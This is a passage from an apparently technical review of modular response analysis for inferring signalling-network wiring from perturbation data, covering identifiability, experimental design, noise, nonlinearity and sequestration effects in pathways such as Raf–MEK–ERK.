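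The test can be done without knowing the connection strengths, even though the rank is that of a table of total effects, which depend on those strengths. The total effect of a perturbation on an input is a sum over all the routes between them, where each route contributes the product of the strengths along it. If every route passes through at least one of k parts, the table is the product of two smaller tables, one from the perturbations to those k parts and the other from the k parts to the inputs, so its rank cannot exceed k. Menger proved in 1927 that the smallest possible k equals the largest number of routes that share no part, which is the maximum flow.

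The rank could still be lower than k if the strengths happened to cancel, for example along two routes with equal and opposite effects. Gross and Blüthgen consider such exact cancellation implausible in a cell. They are more concerned that a connection on the map may have a strength of zero, perhaps because a drug misses one of its targets or because a protein's activity is already saturated. When they simulated a perturbation that failed to affect one of its two targets, the data no longer determined a connection that was identifiable according to the flow test.

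### Connections that determine one another

Even when the flow is too small, the data restrict the unknown strengths. In the example without a perturbation of MEK, the direct effects of Raf and MEK on ERK add up to 1, so a researcher who knows one can calculate the other. Gross and Blüthgen describe such relations with a *matroid*, a mathematical structure that records which members of a collection are independent. Its basic units are *circuits* (unrelated to circuits in neural networks), groups of connections in which the data determine the last strength once the others are fixed. The two connections into ERK form a circuit, and so do the two into Raf.

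Larger networks have more complicated groups. One of the study's examples has six parts and three perturbations. Part 4 has four incoming connections, and two of the perturbations also act on it directly with unknown strength, so there are six unknowns but only three equations. The connection from part 3 and the direct effect of the first perturbation form a pair, in which knowing either one determines the other. With the connection from part 5 and the direct effect of the third perturbation, they form a group of four, in which knowing two independent values determines the rest. The original pair doesn't provide two independent values, because each already determines the other.

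Researchers can use the matroid to decide which connection strengths to set by hand when they have too few perturbations. When comparing two cancer cell lines, for instance, they might fix the strengths they expect to be the same in both. The other estimates depend on these chosen values, so they are better for comparing the cell lines than for measuring any one connection.

### Choosing perturbations for 267 pathways

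The flow test needs no measurements, so an experimenter can use it to plan experiments. Gross and Blüthgen applied it to 267 human pathways from KEGG, each with between 5 and 120 parts. They assumed that the connections in each pathway were known and that an experimenter could perturb any part. They counted how many perturbations it would take to determine the strength of every connection.

One design chose perturbations at random. Another used a simple rule, starting with the parts that can influence the most other parts. A third used the flow test at each step to find the perturbation that would make the most new connections identifiable. On average, the third design needed less than a third as many perturbations as the random one. When the experimenter could also perturb several parts at once, the fraction fell below a quarter. Random combinations did about as well as the simple rule,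 so most of the gain came from choosing the combinations well.

In the six-part network, combining perturbations reduces the number of experiments. Parts 5 and 6 act on each other, and nothing else acts on either of them, so the experimenter has to perturb both to determine the two connections between them. But both perturbations reach part 4 through part 5, so they provide only one of the four independent equations needed to determine the connections into part 4. Perturbing parts 1, 2 and 3 provides the others, for a total of five experiments. *IdentiFlow*, the software that accompanies the study, finds a design with four: perturbing part 6, then parts 1 and 5 together, then part 3, then part 2. No design could use fewer, because part 4 has four incoming connections.

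Planning the perturbations helped most in pathways where many parts cannot influence one another, since a random design wastes perturbations on parts that affect little else. Combining perturbations may cause their effects to merge before they reach the part of interest, and the larger total disturbance may push the cell outside the range in which it responds in proportion to the disturbance.

These savings apply when the map of connections is already correct and only their strengths need measuring. A biologist who doubted the map would have to treat every absent connection as a possible one. In a pathway of 120 parts, each part would then need 119 independent perturbations that do not act on it directly. The benchmark also leaves out measurement noise and the proteins that nobody can perturb. The flow test may be most useful for finding out which questions a laboratory could answer with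 the drugs it has.

### Loops and unmeasured parts

The flow test works for networks with feedback, but it requires measuring every part. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables*, found the conditions under which perturbations determine the connections in linear networks that may contain both loops and unmeasured parts, with no map to start from. The experimenter sets a part's value at random, overriding everything that normally acts on it, rather than pushing the part and letting it settle. The experimenter then observes the other parts at equilibrium. Over many repetitions, any correlation between the part that is set and one that is only observed must come from an effect of the first on the second, not from a hidden common cause.

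Hyttinen and colleagues' main requirement is the *pair condition*. For every ordered pair of parts, at least one experiment must set the first part and observe the second without setting it. Meeting this condition is enough to determine every direct effect between the measured parts. If any pair fails it, they can construct a different wiring that fits all the data.

Their calculation, which combines experiments, also works on the Raf, MEK and ERK loop. Setting Raf to 1 raises MEK and ERK to 1. Setting MEK to 1 raises ERK to 1 and lowers Raf to −0.5. If a is the direct effect of Raf on ERK and b is that of MEK, the first experiment gives a + b = 1 and the second gives b − 0.5a = 1, so a = 0 and b = 1. If nobody can set MEK, only the first equation remains, as before.

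The missing experiment is harder to do without when some parts are unmeasured. Suppose A raises B with strength 0.5, B raises C with strength 0.8, and A also raises C directly with strength 0.1. The total effect of A on C is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. In an alternative wiring, B does not act on C, A raises C directly with strength 0.5, and a hidden part makes B and C vary together by influencing both. An experimenter who never sets B while observing C cannot tell these wirings apart, even with unlimited data on how the three parts vary.

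Setting several parts independently in the same experiment reduces the number of experiments needed, because the researcher can separate their effects statistically. For six parts, four experiments satisfy the pair condition if they set parts 1, 2 and 3; 3, 4 and 5; 1, 5 and 6; and 2, 4 and 6. Hyttinen and colleagues note that an experimenter who always picked the experiment covering the most new pairs could need five. Gross and Blüthgen's step-by-step design could in principle also require more experiments than necessary, but on KEGG pathways with up to 15 parts it did as well as a search through every possible order of single perturbations.

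In *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (2012), Hyttinen and colleagues extend the pair condition to studies that measure different parts. Ten well-chosen experiments can satisfy the condition for up to 252 parts, but the researchers expect most real collections of data to fall well short of it and leave the great majority of direct effects undetermined.

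Few drugs can hold a protein at a chosen value. The method also works with pushes that leave a part's normal influences in place, but then the experimenter must measure the size of each push and apply the pushes independently of one another. MRA does not need the sizes. *Path-Based Conditions for Local Network Identifiability* (Legat and Hendrickx, 2021) considers such pushes in networks with a known map when the experimenter can measure only some parts. Its conditions also count separate routes, but the necessary condition does not match the sufficient one, so some cases remain undecided. The requirements are stricter still if each instrument records an unknown mixture of parts. For linear networks measured this way, *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) proves that the experimenter must in general target every part except one.

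### What the responses cannot supply

A response matrix alone never determines a unique wiring. Suppose that Raf's activity changed at a rate equal to the sum of the true rates for Raf and MEK. Both true rates are zero at a steady state, so every steady state would be the same as before, but the connections into Raf would be different. Researchers can reject this alternative only because they know that their perturbation of MEK does not act directly on Raf, whereas it would in the altered system.

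To infer a unique wiring from steady-state responses, researchers therefore need N − 1 such facts for each part, about either the perturbations or the absent connections. The perturbations must also reach each part's inputs by enough separate routes. MRA's other assumptions still apply, although researchers can allow for unmeasured parts if their experiments meet the stricter conditions of Hyttinen and colleagues.

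When the data can't determine all of a network's connections, researchers often assume that there are few of them. Steinke, Seeger and Tsuda (2007), in *Experimental design for efficient identification of gene regulatory networks*, built this assumption into their method and substantially reduced the number of experiments it needed. Another common assumption, *faithfulness*, is that two parts with no correlation have no causal connection, rather than two connections whose effects cancel out.

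Favouring few connections does not always single out one wiring. Without a perturbation of MEK, two wirings with a single arrow into Raf fit the data, one in which ERK inhibits Raf with strength −0.5 and one in which MEK activates it with strength 1. A method that also favours weak connections would choose the first, which happens to be correct. That criterion cannot identify the input to ERK, because the single arrow could come from either Raf or MEK, with strength 1 in both cases. Choosing between them requires biochemical evidence, which shows that MEK phosphorylates ERK, or an experiment that perturbs MEK.

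## Simulated pathways and engineered gene circuits: noise and the size of the perturbation

Even when a set of perturbations determines every connection in a network, measurement errors can make the inferred wiring wrong. Biologists cannot easily spot such mistakes in a natural pathway because they don't know its wiring, so they test MRA on networks whose wiring they do know. Some simulate a pathway on a computer, and others put a small engineered gene circuit into living cells. Neural-network researchers run similar tests on transformers with built-in circuits.

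### Why inversion amplifies noise

Take the earlier example of Raf, MEK and ERK, but suppose that ERK activates Raf with strength 0.9 instead of inhibiting it. The other two connections still have strength 1. A push on one protein now travels round the loop again and again, losing only a tenth of its strength each time, so a push of one unit grows to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 units. The total responses are:

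| | Push on Raf | Push on MEK | Push on ERK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of Raf | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Response of MEK | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Response of ERK | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Inverting this matrix gives the correct connections. But suppose the experimenter misreads one entry, R₁₃, the response of Raf to the push on ERK, as 9.5 instead of 9. The two equations for Raf become

9 = 10r₁₂ + 10r₁₃

9.5 = 9r₁₂ + 10r₁₃

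Subtracting the second from the first gives r₁₂ = −0.5, so r₁₃ = 1.4. An error of less than 6% in one measurement has produced a false inhibition of Raf by MEK and raised the feedback from 0.9 to 1.4. The same measurement also appears in the equations for MEK, where the error doubles the effect of Raf on MEK to 2 and produces a false inhibition of MEK by ERK with strength −1. Only the two connections into ERK are correct, because their equations do not use R₁₃. With the original feedback of −0.5, the same percentage error would change each connection by at most about 0.02.

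The difference arises because positive feedback makes all three proteins rise together, whichever one the experimenter perturbs. If we draw each column of the matrix as an arrow in three-dimensional space, no two arrows are more than three degrees apart, whereas in the original example the angles were between 55 and 90 degrees. We infer which protein acts on which from the differences between the columns. Here those differences are only 1 in a response of 10, so an error of 0.5 is small compared with the response but half as large as the difference.

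The *condition number* of a matrix measures this sensitivity. It is the largest factor by which inverting the matrix can magnify a small relative error in the matrix as a whole. It is about 2.6 for the original example and about 50 for the one with positive feedback. When one column is an exact combination of the others, the condition number is infinite, the matrix has no inverse, and some connections cannot be determined from the data. A connection can therefore be identifiable in principle but too sensitive to noise to measure in practice.

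This may partly explain why Santos and colleagues found wider ranges for several connections in PC-12 cells under NGF, where the feedback was positive, than under EGF.

### What a larger perturbation gains and loses

An experimenter calculates each response from two measurements, taken before and after the perturbation. Suppose each measurement has a typical error of 5%. If the perturbation lowers a protein from 100 to 90, the measured fall is 10, with a typical error of about 7. If it lowers the protein from 100 to 20, the fall is 80, with a typical error of about 5. A larger perturbation therefore gives a more precise response matrix to invert.

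However, a larger perturbation also introduces a systematic error, or *bias*. MRA defines a direct effect as the slope of a curve at the unperturbed state, but a large perturbation gives the average slope over a long stretch of that curve. Suppose that Y = X/(1 + X), so Y levels off as X increases, and X is normally 1. The true strength of the connection is 0.5, because a 1% rise in X raises Y by 0.5%. Biologists usually calculate a fractional change by dividing the difference between two values by their average. By this formula, lowering X by 25% gives a strength of 0.54, and lowering it by 80% gives 0.75.

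If each measurement of Y has a typical error of 10%, a single experiment would give about 0.54 ± 0.49 with the small perturbation and 0.75 ± 0.08 with the large one. Estimates from the small perturbation are nearly right on average, but any one could easily be close to zero or even negative. The large perturbation reliably gives a positive connection that is too strong. Repeating the experiment would reduce the random error in both cases but not the bias.

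### Two simulated pathways

Thomaseth, Fey and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of measurement noise, experimental design, and estimation methods*, simulated two three-part pathways to find out which error matters more in MRA. One was the MAPK pathway, a cascade from Raf to MEK to ERK with negative feedback from ERK to Raf. The other was part of the cell's response to DNA damage, in which the protein ATM activates p53, p53 activates MDM2, and MDM2 lowers p53. The MAPK model's responses were close to proportional to the perturbations, but the p53 model's were strongly nonlinear.

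The team modelled the noise on Western blots, a common way of measuring proteins with antibodies. If x is the true concentration, the measured value is

z = xη + ε

where η is a random factor and ε is a random amount added to the result. The factor produced typical errors of about 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on the setting. The team drew 10,000 noisy versions of the data and ran MRA on each.

The errors in the response matrix had a roughly bell-shaped distribution, like ordinary measurement noise. The errors in the inferred connections were instead *heavy-tailed*, meaning that most of the estimates were fairly close together but a few were extremely far off. The heavy tails came mainly from the step that turns total effects into direct ones.

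The positive-feedback example shows how this can happen. Suppose the experimenter also misreads MEK's response to the perturbation of ERK, as 9.9 instead of 9. The second equation for Raf becomes 9.5 = 9.9r₁₂ + 10r₁₃, and the spurious inhibition grows from −0.5 to −5. This is because the calculation divides by the difference between two of MEK's responses, which noise has reduced from 1 to 0.1. If the estimates have very heavy tails, their average may never converge, however many are taken. Averaging the measured responses and inverting once is therefore safer than inverting each replicate and averaging the results.

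Thomaseth and colleagues compared the effects of lowering the amount of each protein by 80%, 50% or 25% and of raising it by 50%. They ranked the connections in each inferred network by strength, then scored the network by checking, at each possible cutoff, which connections were correct and had the right sign. A perfect network scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.25 on average. The 80% reduction gave good networks even with high noise. The 50% reduction did very well at intermediate noise, but its scores fell more as noise increased. The 25% reduction and the 50% increase did worse in every setting.

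Thomaseth and colleagues made three recommendations:

1. Use large perturbations, even if the system is nonlinear.
2. Measure each protein once in unperturbed cells and use that value as the control for all the perturbations. An error in the control then affects all of that protein's responses, but in the simulations separate controls were no better.
3. Take the mean of at least three replicates and use it in the standard calculation, rather than fitting the replicates by regression. Going from one replicate to three made the estimates much more consistent, while going from three to six helped much less.

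The p53 model is the hardest case for the first recommendation. Large perturbations strongly biased the estimates of some connections, and adding replicates did not reduce the bias. Thomaseth and colleagues still preferred large perturbations because they gave the least scattered estimates, and an estimate with the wrong strength still gives the right arrow if its sign is correct. But an experimenter who doesn't know the system cannot be sure that the bias hasn't changed any signs.

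Both simulated pathways also had negative feedback, so the simulations did not cover strong positive feedback, where inversion can amplify noise much more. With positive feedback, a large perturbation may also push a bistable system, such as PC-12 cells under NGF, into its other state. Thomaseth and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not apply after such a jump, and that the jump may be hard to detect in an experiment.

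### Two circuits built into human cells

A simulation includes only the complications its designers thought of. Kang, Moore and colleagues (2015), in *Discriminating direct and indirect connectivities in biological networks*, tested MRA in living cells by building two three-gene circuits and putting them into human embryonic kidney cells. The genes, X, Y and Z, each produced a fluorescent protein of a different colour, so the team could measure all three in individual cells.

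In the first circuit, a *feed-forward loop*, X activates Z both directly and through Y. Gene X is always on and makes a protein that switches on Y when the drug doxycycline is present. Both X and Y make a second activator, which switches on Z when another compound, ponasterone A, is present. The second circuit is a *cascade*, in which X can act on Z only through Y. To make it, the team disabled the two genes that X uses to make the second activator by inserting a single DNA base into each. The two circuits were otherwise almost identical.

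The team first checked the wiring by adding the two compounds separately and together. Ponasterone A alone switched on Z in the feed-forward loop, while the cascade needed both compounds. They then reduced each gene's output with small interfering RNAs, at a low dose (0.1 picomoles) and a high dose (1 picomole), and measured the cells 48 hours later.

When Kang and colleagues applied MRA to the population averages and allowed for measurement error, most connections were not statistically significant. The calculation also gave a direct inhibition between X and Z, which neither circuit contains. They suggested it might come from mild *retroactivity*, in which a downstream part disturbs the part that acts on it.

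They then used a method called *bootstrapping*. From the measured cells, they drew a random sample of the same size, allowing the same cell to appear more than once, calculated the average fluorescence and applied MRA. They repeated this 2,000 times to see how much each connection varied. The inferred strengths were:

| | Feed-forward, low dose | Feed-forward, high dose | Cascade, low dose | Cascade, high dose |
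|---|---|---|---|---|
| X on Y | 0.39 | 1.77 | 2.01 | 2.15 |
| X on Z | 1.86 | 0.62 | −0.48 | −0.22 |
| Y on Z | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

Kang and colleagues concluded that they had recovered all the relevant connections with greater confidence. Every connection that exists was inferred with the right sign, but the result for the cascade still includes a negative direct effect of X on Z, where the true direct effect is zero. The true uncertainty may also be larger than their estimate, because resampling cells shows how much the result depends on which cells the team happened to measure, but not how much it would change if they grew and treated another dish of cells.

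In the feed-forward loop, the strongest connection changed with the dose. At the low dose, X seemed to act on Z mainly directly (1.86) rather than through Y (0.39 × 0.70 ≈ 0.27). At the high dose, the route through Y (1.77 × 0.41 ≈ 0.73) was slightly stronger than the direct one (0.62). The team also added an intermediate dose and found that each increase in dose strengthened the inferred effect of X on Y and weakened that of X on Z. In the cascade, the inferred strengths changed little, except that the effect of Y on Z was somewhat weaker at the high dose.

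Kang and colleagues suggest that Y buffers small disturbances. A slight reduction in X would then barely change Y and would affect Z mostly through the direct route, whereas a larger reduction would also affect Z through Y. They propose using such shifts to detect direct connections. If one connection from X strengthens as the dose increases while another weakens, X may act on the target by two routes.

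This explanation is incomplete because any buffering by Y should also appear in the cascade, where X acts on Y through the same doxycycline-dependent activator. Yet at the low dose, the inferred effect of X on Y was 0.39 in the feed-forward loop and 2.01 in the cascade. The circuits may have interacted differently with the cell, or the low dose may have worked differently in the two sets of cells. Testing more circuits would show whether the proposed signature comes from the wiring or from something particular to these two.

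### Which dose to trust

These results seem to conflict with the advice to use large perturbations. The high dose made the route through Y look as important as the direct one. But MRA defines direct effects for small changes, so the low dose should give better estimates of them if the noise is manageable.

The best dose depends partly on what the experimenter wants to know. Both doses gave the feed-forward loop three positive connections, so either would have been enough to draw the arrows. Thomaseth and colleagues mostly judged networks by which connections they contained. Their score is higher when real connections rank above absent ones and does not depend on the order of the real ones, so it would not have registered the change that Kang and colleagues saw. But a biologist who wanted to know which route to block would have drawn different conclusions from the two doses.

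In *Modular response analysis reformulated as a multilinear regression problem*, Borg, Colinge and Ravel (2023) show that the best perturbation size also depends on the noise and the system. They simulated a kinase cascade with six parts, counting different phosphorylated forms separately. Without noise, smaller perturbations gave smaller errors, and halving a reaction's maximum speed caused a larger error than raising it by 50%. Some connections with a true strength of zero were estimated as clearly non-zero, only because of the nonlinearity. When they added noise of up to 1% of the average concentration, 1% perturbations gave huge errors and larger perturbations did better. They chose a 50% increase as a compromise, although it had been one of the worst choices in the MAPK model of Thomaseth and colleagues.

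An experimenter studying a new pathway does not know in advance which dose is the best compromise. Testing several doses would at least show whether the inferred strengths change with the dose, as they did in the feed-forward loop. Standard MRA cannot combine several doses in one calculation, because it uses exactly one perturbation for each part.

### MRA as regression

Borg and colleagues removed this restriction by treating MRA as a regression problem. The standard calculation has exactly as many equations as unknown strengths, so it fits the data perfectly, including the noise. In the regression version, every replicate and every dose adds an equation of the same form:

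Δx_i = Σ r_ijΔx_j + error

where the sum runs over all the other parts. There are now more equations than unknowns, and in general no set of strengths satisfies them all. The usual choice, *least squares*, is the set that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.

In the positive-feedback example, suppose the experimenter repeats the push on ERK twice and measures Raf's responses as 9.5, 8.8 and 8.9. Least squares gives r₁₂ = −0.07 and r₁₃ = 0.97, much closer to the true values of 0 and 0.9 than the −0.5 and 1.4 from the first reading alone. Averaging the three readings first would give the same answer here, but regression is more useful when the experiments differ in size or when some parts have more replicates than others.

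Thomaseth and colleagues found that averaging tended to work better than regression. One weakness of ordinary least squares is that it assumes noise only on the left side of the equation, whereas the responses on the right are just as noisy. Borg and colleagues argue instead that least squares did poorly in the earlier study because Thomaseth and colleagues applied it to each replicate separately. The choice between averaging and regression made little practical difference to the networks inferred in that study, since the two methods scored similarly in almost every setting.

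A bigger advantage of regression in large networks is that it can remove weak connections. Most genes act directly on only a few others, but noise makes standard MRA estimate a non-zero strength for almost every connection. Borg and colleagues tried several remedies. *Threshold linear regression* sets the weakest estimates to zero. *Stepwise* regression looks for a small set of inputs that explains a part's responses, for example by adding one input at a time. The *LASSO* penalises the total size of the strengths, which makes many of them exactly zero.

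### Testing for nonlinearity

With replicates at several doses, the experimenter can also test whether the straight-line model fits. *Testing and overcoming the limitations of modular response analysis* (Borg, Colinge and Ravel, 2025) uses a *lack-of-fit test*, which measures the noise from the scatter among replicates of the same perturbation. If the average responses lie further from the fitted model than this noise can explain, the model is probably wrong. The test rejected the straight-line model for two of the three kinases in a simulated network, and for none of the genes in a network with truly linear dynamics.

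When the straight-line model fails, Borg and colleagues add *second-order terms*, the squares of the responses and the products of pairs of responses. These terms allow the relationship between two parts to curve and two inputs to reinforce each other. They also increase the number of unknowns in a network of N parts from N(N − 1) to N(N − 1)(N + 2)/2, which for ten parts is an increase from 90 to 540.

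The team measured the distance between the true and inferred connection strengths at several noise levels. These are the results for the three-kinase network and a six-part kinase cascade:

| Noise | Three kinases, straight-line | Three kinases, second-order | Six parts, straight-line | Six parts, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.254 | 0.009 | 0.871 | 0.036 |
| 0.1% | 0.253 | 0.106 | 0.873 | 0.190 |
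| 0.3% | 0.253 | 0.227 | 0.877 | 0.455 |
| 0.5% | 0.253 | 0.361 | 0.880 | 0.722 |
| 0.7% | 0.254 | 0.508 | 0.888 | 0.974 |

The straight-line model's error hardly changes with noise, because almost all of it is bias. The second-order model removes nearly all the bias but is so sensitive to noise that it is less accurate than the straight-line model in both networks once the noise reaches 0.7%. Thomaseth and colleagues considered errors of 5% to 20% realistic for Western blots. At that level, second-order terms would probably add more error than they remove unless the experimenter had very many replicates.

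The 2025 method also allows perturbations that act directly on more than one part, provided the experiments still supply enough independent equations. In one two-part example, each perturbation acted directly on both parts, and the true connections were both −1. Standard MRA gave 0.25 and 1, so both signs were wrong, while the 2025 method gave −1.46 and −0.68.

### From three parts to nearly a thousand

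Noise becomes a greater problem as networks grow. A network of 1,000 genes has 999,000 possible directed connections, and most of the responses may be indirect. *Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects* reports that indirect effects outnumber direct ones for most effect sizes in simulated networks of 2,000 genes. Treating the largest responses as direct connections would therefore produce many false connections.

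The 2023 study tested the regression methods on networks from DREAM4, a public competition in network inference. The organisers provided simulated data for five networks of 10 genes and five of 100, in which about 80% of the possible connections were absent. They perturbed each gene both by reducing its activity and by removing it completely. Standard MRA did reasonably well on the 10-gene networks with complete removals, but was close to random guessing in the other three combinations of network size and perturbation. By the competition's main criterion, the best stepwise method would have ranked third for 10 genes and first for 100.

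Another statistical version of MRA was also sensitive to the type of perturbation. *Reverse engineering gene regulatory networks by modular response analysis* (Klinger and Blüthgen, 2018) tested it on simulated gene networks. According to Borg and colleagues, the method ranked third on the 10-gene networks with complete gene removals but only 25th with partial reductions. This fits the advice to perturb strongly.

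Borg and colleagues also ran simulations with up to 1,000 genes. Standard MRA's errors varied too widely to fit on their graphs, while threshold linear regression remained much more accurate. They generated the responses by applying the MRA formula in reverse to a known set of connections and then adding noise, so the responses were exactly linear before the noise was added, however strong the perturbation. The test shows that regression works despite noise in large networks, but it leaves out the bias that large perturbations cause in real cells.

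In *Application of modular response analysis to medium- to large-size biological systems*, Mekedem, Ravel and Colinge (2022) applied MRA to real data on this scale. Their largest data set came from nine human cell lines in which experimenters had reduced the activity of 815 to 938 genes, one at a time, and measured the responses of the same genes. The equations for each gene's incoming connections can be solved separately, so the team divided the work among many processors. They also adjusted each connection strength for the typical strengths in its row and column, then kept only the highest-ranking connections.

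Mekedem and colleagues compared the results with STRING, a database of known and predicted relationships between proteins. With the adjustment, MRA found more of the listed pairs than two widely used methods based on statistical dependence between genes, and about as many as a third method. The differences were consistent but small, and the methods had almost the same overall accuracy. They note that STRING is noisy, incomplete and not specific to any cell type.

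STRING also doesn't give the direction or sign of a relationship, so for the comparison the team had to ignore signs and keep only the stronger of the two possible connections between each pair of genes. The test could therefore show whether MRA found related genes, but not whether it correctly identified which gene acts on the other or whether the effect is activation or inhibition. The small circuits of Kang and colleagues test the wiring more strictly, although they have only three genes each.

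In the large data sets, MRA had a clearer advantage over the other methods when experimenters partly reduced each gene's activity than when they removed the gene completely. Mekedem and colleagues suggest that complete removal may take the cell outside the range in which MRA's linear approximation works. The DREAM4 results pointed in the opposite direction, but the data sets differ in noise, size, cell type and perturbation strength. Applying both kinds of perturbation to the same genes in the same cells, with replicates, would separate the effect of perturbation strength from the effects of the other differences.

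## A minimal enzyme system: feedback, hidden coupling and wrong signs

Prabakaran, Gunawardena and Sontag (2014), in *Paradoxical results in perturbation-based signaling network reconstruction*, perturbed ERK in a mixture of purified proteins. ERK seemed to activate MEK under one perturbation and to repress MEK under another. Replicates and a well-chosen dose can reduce the errors caused by noise and nonlinearity, but they don't help with this problem.

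### Two ways to perturb ERK

The team rebuilt part of the pathway outside the cell by combining Raf, MEK and ERK with two phosphatases, enzymes that remove phosphate groups. The Raf was a mutant that is always active, so it supplied a constant signal. It phosphorylated MEK, and active MEK phosphorylated ERK. The phosphatase PP2A reversed the first step, and the other phosphatase, PTP, reversed the second. The mixture contained no unknown protein that could carry a signal from ERK back to MEK, as a living cell might.

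Prabakaran and colleagues treated MEK and ERK as two modules. Each module's output was the total amount of the phosphorylated protein, whether free or bound to another protein. They perturbed the ERK module by changing either the total amount of ERK or the amount of PTP. In a network of two modules, the direct effect of ERK on MEK is the change in MEK's output divided by the change in ERK's output. This ratio was positive when they varied total ERK and negative when they varied PTP.

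Missing data cannot explain the contradiction, because each pair of perturbations (one of MEK and one of ERK) gives a unique answer. Prabakaran and colleagues therefore distinguish the contradiction from the problem of unidentifiable connections.

### Why the signs differ

MEK has to bind to ERK to phosphorylate it. While the two proteins are bound, that MEK is unavailable for other reactions, an effect called *sequestration*. In the team's model, active MEK can lose its phosphate groups only when it is not bound to ERK.

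Let T be the total amount of MEK, M the free active MEK and C the complex of active MEK with ERK. The rest, T − M − C, is inactive. Inactive MEK becomes active at rate k₁ per molecule, and free active MEK becomes inactive at rate k₂. At steady state, the complex forms as fast as it breaks up, so these two processes must balance:

k₁(T − M − C) = k₂M

Solving for free active MEK, and then adding C to get all the active MEK, gives

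M = k₁(T − C)/(k₁ + k₂)

M + C = (k₁T + k₂C)/(k₁ + k₂)

More complex therefore means less free active MEK but more active MEK in total, because binding protects MEK from being switched off.

Adding ERK provides more unphosphorylated ERK for MEK to bind, so C and total active MEK both rise. Phosphorylated ERK also rises, so ERK appears to activate MEK. Adding PTP turns phosphorylated ERK back into unphosphorylated ERK, which again binds to MEK and raises total active MEK. But phosphorylated ERK falls, so ERK appears to repress MEK. In this model, the two perturbations give opposite signs for ERK's apparent effect on MEK, whatever the reaction rates.

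The amounts below satisfy the model's steady-state equations for one choice of rates, with k₁ = k₂ and 100 units of MEK:

| | Start | ERK raised from 60 to 85 | PTP raised from 8 to 15.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free active MEK (M) | 40 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| MEK–ERK complex (C) | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Total active MEK | 60 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Free unphosphorylated ERK | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Total phosphorylated ERK | 25 | 40 | 15 |

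MEK ends up in the same state in both experiments, but the inferred effect of ERK on MEK is 2.5/15, or about 0.17, in the first and 2.5/(−10), or −0.25, in the second. Measuring only free active MEK would not resolve the contradiction, because it falls by 2.5 in both experiments and the two signs would swap.

Lill and colleagues attribute the contradiction to a violation of MRA's assumption that modules are insulated. The amount of complex depends on how much unphosphorylated ERK is available, so total ERK appears in the equations for both MEK and ERK. The amount of PTP appears only in the equation for ERK, so changing it is a valid perturbation. By this analysis, the positive effect is false. The negative effect is real, although no enzyme mediates it. When more ERK is phosphorylated, less unphosphorylated ERK is left to bind and protect MEK.

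This loading of an upstream part by a downstream one is the *retroactivity* that Kang and colleagues suspected in their gene circuits. In a longer cascade, each protein binds the enzyme that activates it. *Kinase inhibitors can produce off-target effects and activate linked pathways by retroactivity* explains that the resulting disturbance can travel up through several steps. A drug that acts on a downstream kinase may therefore change an upstream one even without a feedback connection between them.

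Prabakaran and colleagues concluded from their results that it is "seriously misleading" to picture signalling networks as made up of activation and repression links, and they called for a fundamental rethinking of how biologists infer them. Lill and colleagues' explanation is less drastic, since under it MRA remains valid for perturbations that meet its assumptions. But choosing such perturbations requires knowing which proteins bind to each other, and in a poorly understood pathway this may be part of what the experiment was meant to find out. Perturbing the same module in two ways provides a partial check. If the inferred connections disagree by more than noise and nonlinearity can explain, at least one perturbation probably also acts on another module.

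### Separating sequestration from regulation

Lill and colleagues extended MRA to deal with sequestration. Their method requires separate measurements of free active MEK (M) and of the complex (C). It replaces MEK's output with the weighted sum M + aC, where the experimenter can vary a. Setting a to 0 counts only free active MEK, and setting it to 1 counts all active MEK.

According to the equation for M, each extra unit of complex lowers free active MEK by k₁/(k₁ + k₂). If a has exactly this value, the rise in aC cancels the fall in M, and the output no longer responds to ERK. In the table, k₁ and k₂ are equal, so a is 1/2 and the output is 50 in every column. Both perturbations now show no effect of ERK on MEK, although MEK still activates ERK.

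The experimenter can find the right value of a without knowing k₁ or k₂ by repeating the MRA calculation on the same measurements with many values of a. Sequestration moves M and C in opposite directions, so at some positive value of a the two changes cancel and the inferred connection changes sign. If ERK regulated MEK through an enzyme and sequestration were weak, M and C would rise or fall together, and no positive value of a could make the changes cancel. Lill and colleagues therefore attribute a connection to sequestration if its sign changes with a, and to regulation if it does not.

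This rule was tested on simulated cascades of three kinases. Standard MRA inferred feedback connections even when a cascade had none, and the right weights removed all of them. When the third kinase regulated the first, the weighted method kept that connection and removed the two caused by sequestration.

The rule is less reliable when a kinase both regulates and sequesters the one directly above it, because MRA finds only the dominant effect. In one simulation, the third kinase could speed up the activation of the second by a factor of up to 50.5, and the method correctly identified a regulatory feedback. When the maximum factor was 1.75, the method attributed the connection to sequestration alone. A change of sign is therefore evidence of sequestration but does not rule out weak regulation.

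If one kinase activates several others, there may be no single set of weights that removes all the sequestration effects, and different perturbations can still give different connections. Lill and colleagues recommend the weights that minimize the sum of the squares of these effects. Pathways that compete for the same protein have the same problem. In cascades where each protein inhibits the next, the experimenter also has to know which member of each complex is the enzyme.

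The new output also changes which perturbations are valid. Perturbing k₁ or k₂ was acceptable when the output was total active MEK, but not when it is the weighted sum, because the correct weight depends on both rates. An experimenter could therefore change the amount of ERK, but should not change the activity of Raf or PP2A, which determine k₁ and k₂.

### Strong feedback, weak response

Negative feedback can make a strong pathway look weak even when every perturbation is legitimate. Return to the chain in which Raf activates MEK and MEK activates ERK, each with strength 1, and let ERK inhibit Raf with strength g. As before, a push of one unit on Raf raises all three proteins by the same amount, x, but now x = 1 − gx, which gives

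x = 1/(1 + g)

The total response of ERK is 2/3 when g is 0.5, but only 0.1 when g is 9. Ranking pathways by total response would put the pathway with g = 9 far below the other, even though the connections from Raf to MEK and from MEK to ERK are equally strong in both. Self-repair in language models can mislead researchers in a similar way.

With exact data, MRA is not misled. For g = 9, the total responses are:

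| | Push on Raf | Push on MEK | Push on ERK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of Raf | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Response of MEK | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Response of ERK | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The rows of the inverse are (1, 0, 9), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Reversing the signs gives the true wiring, including the feedback of −9.

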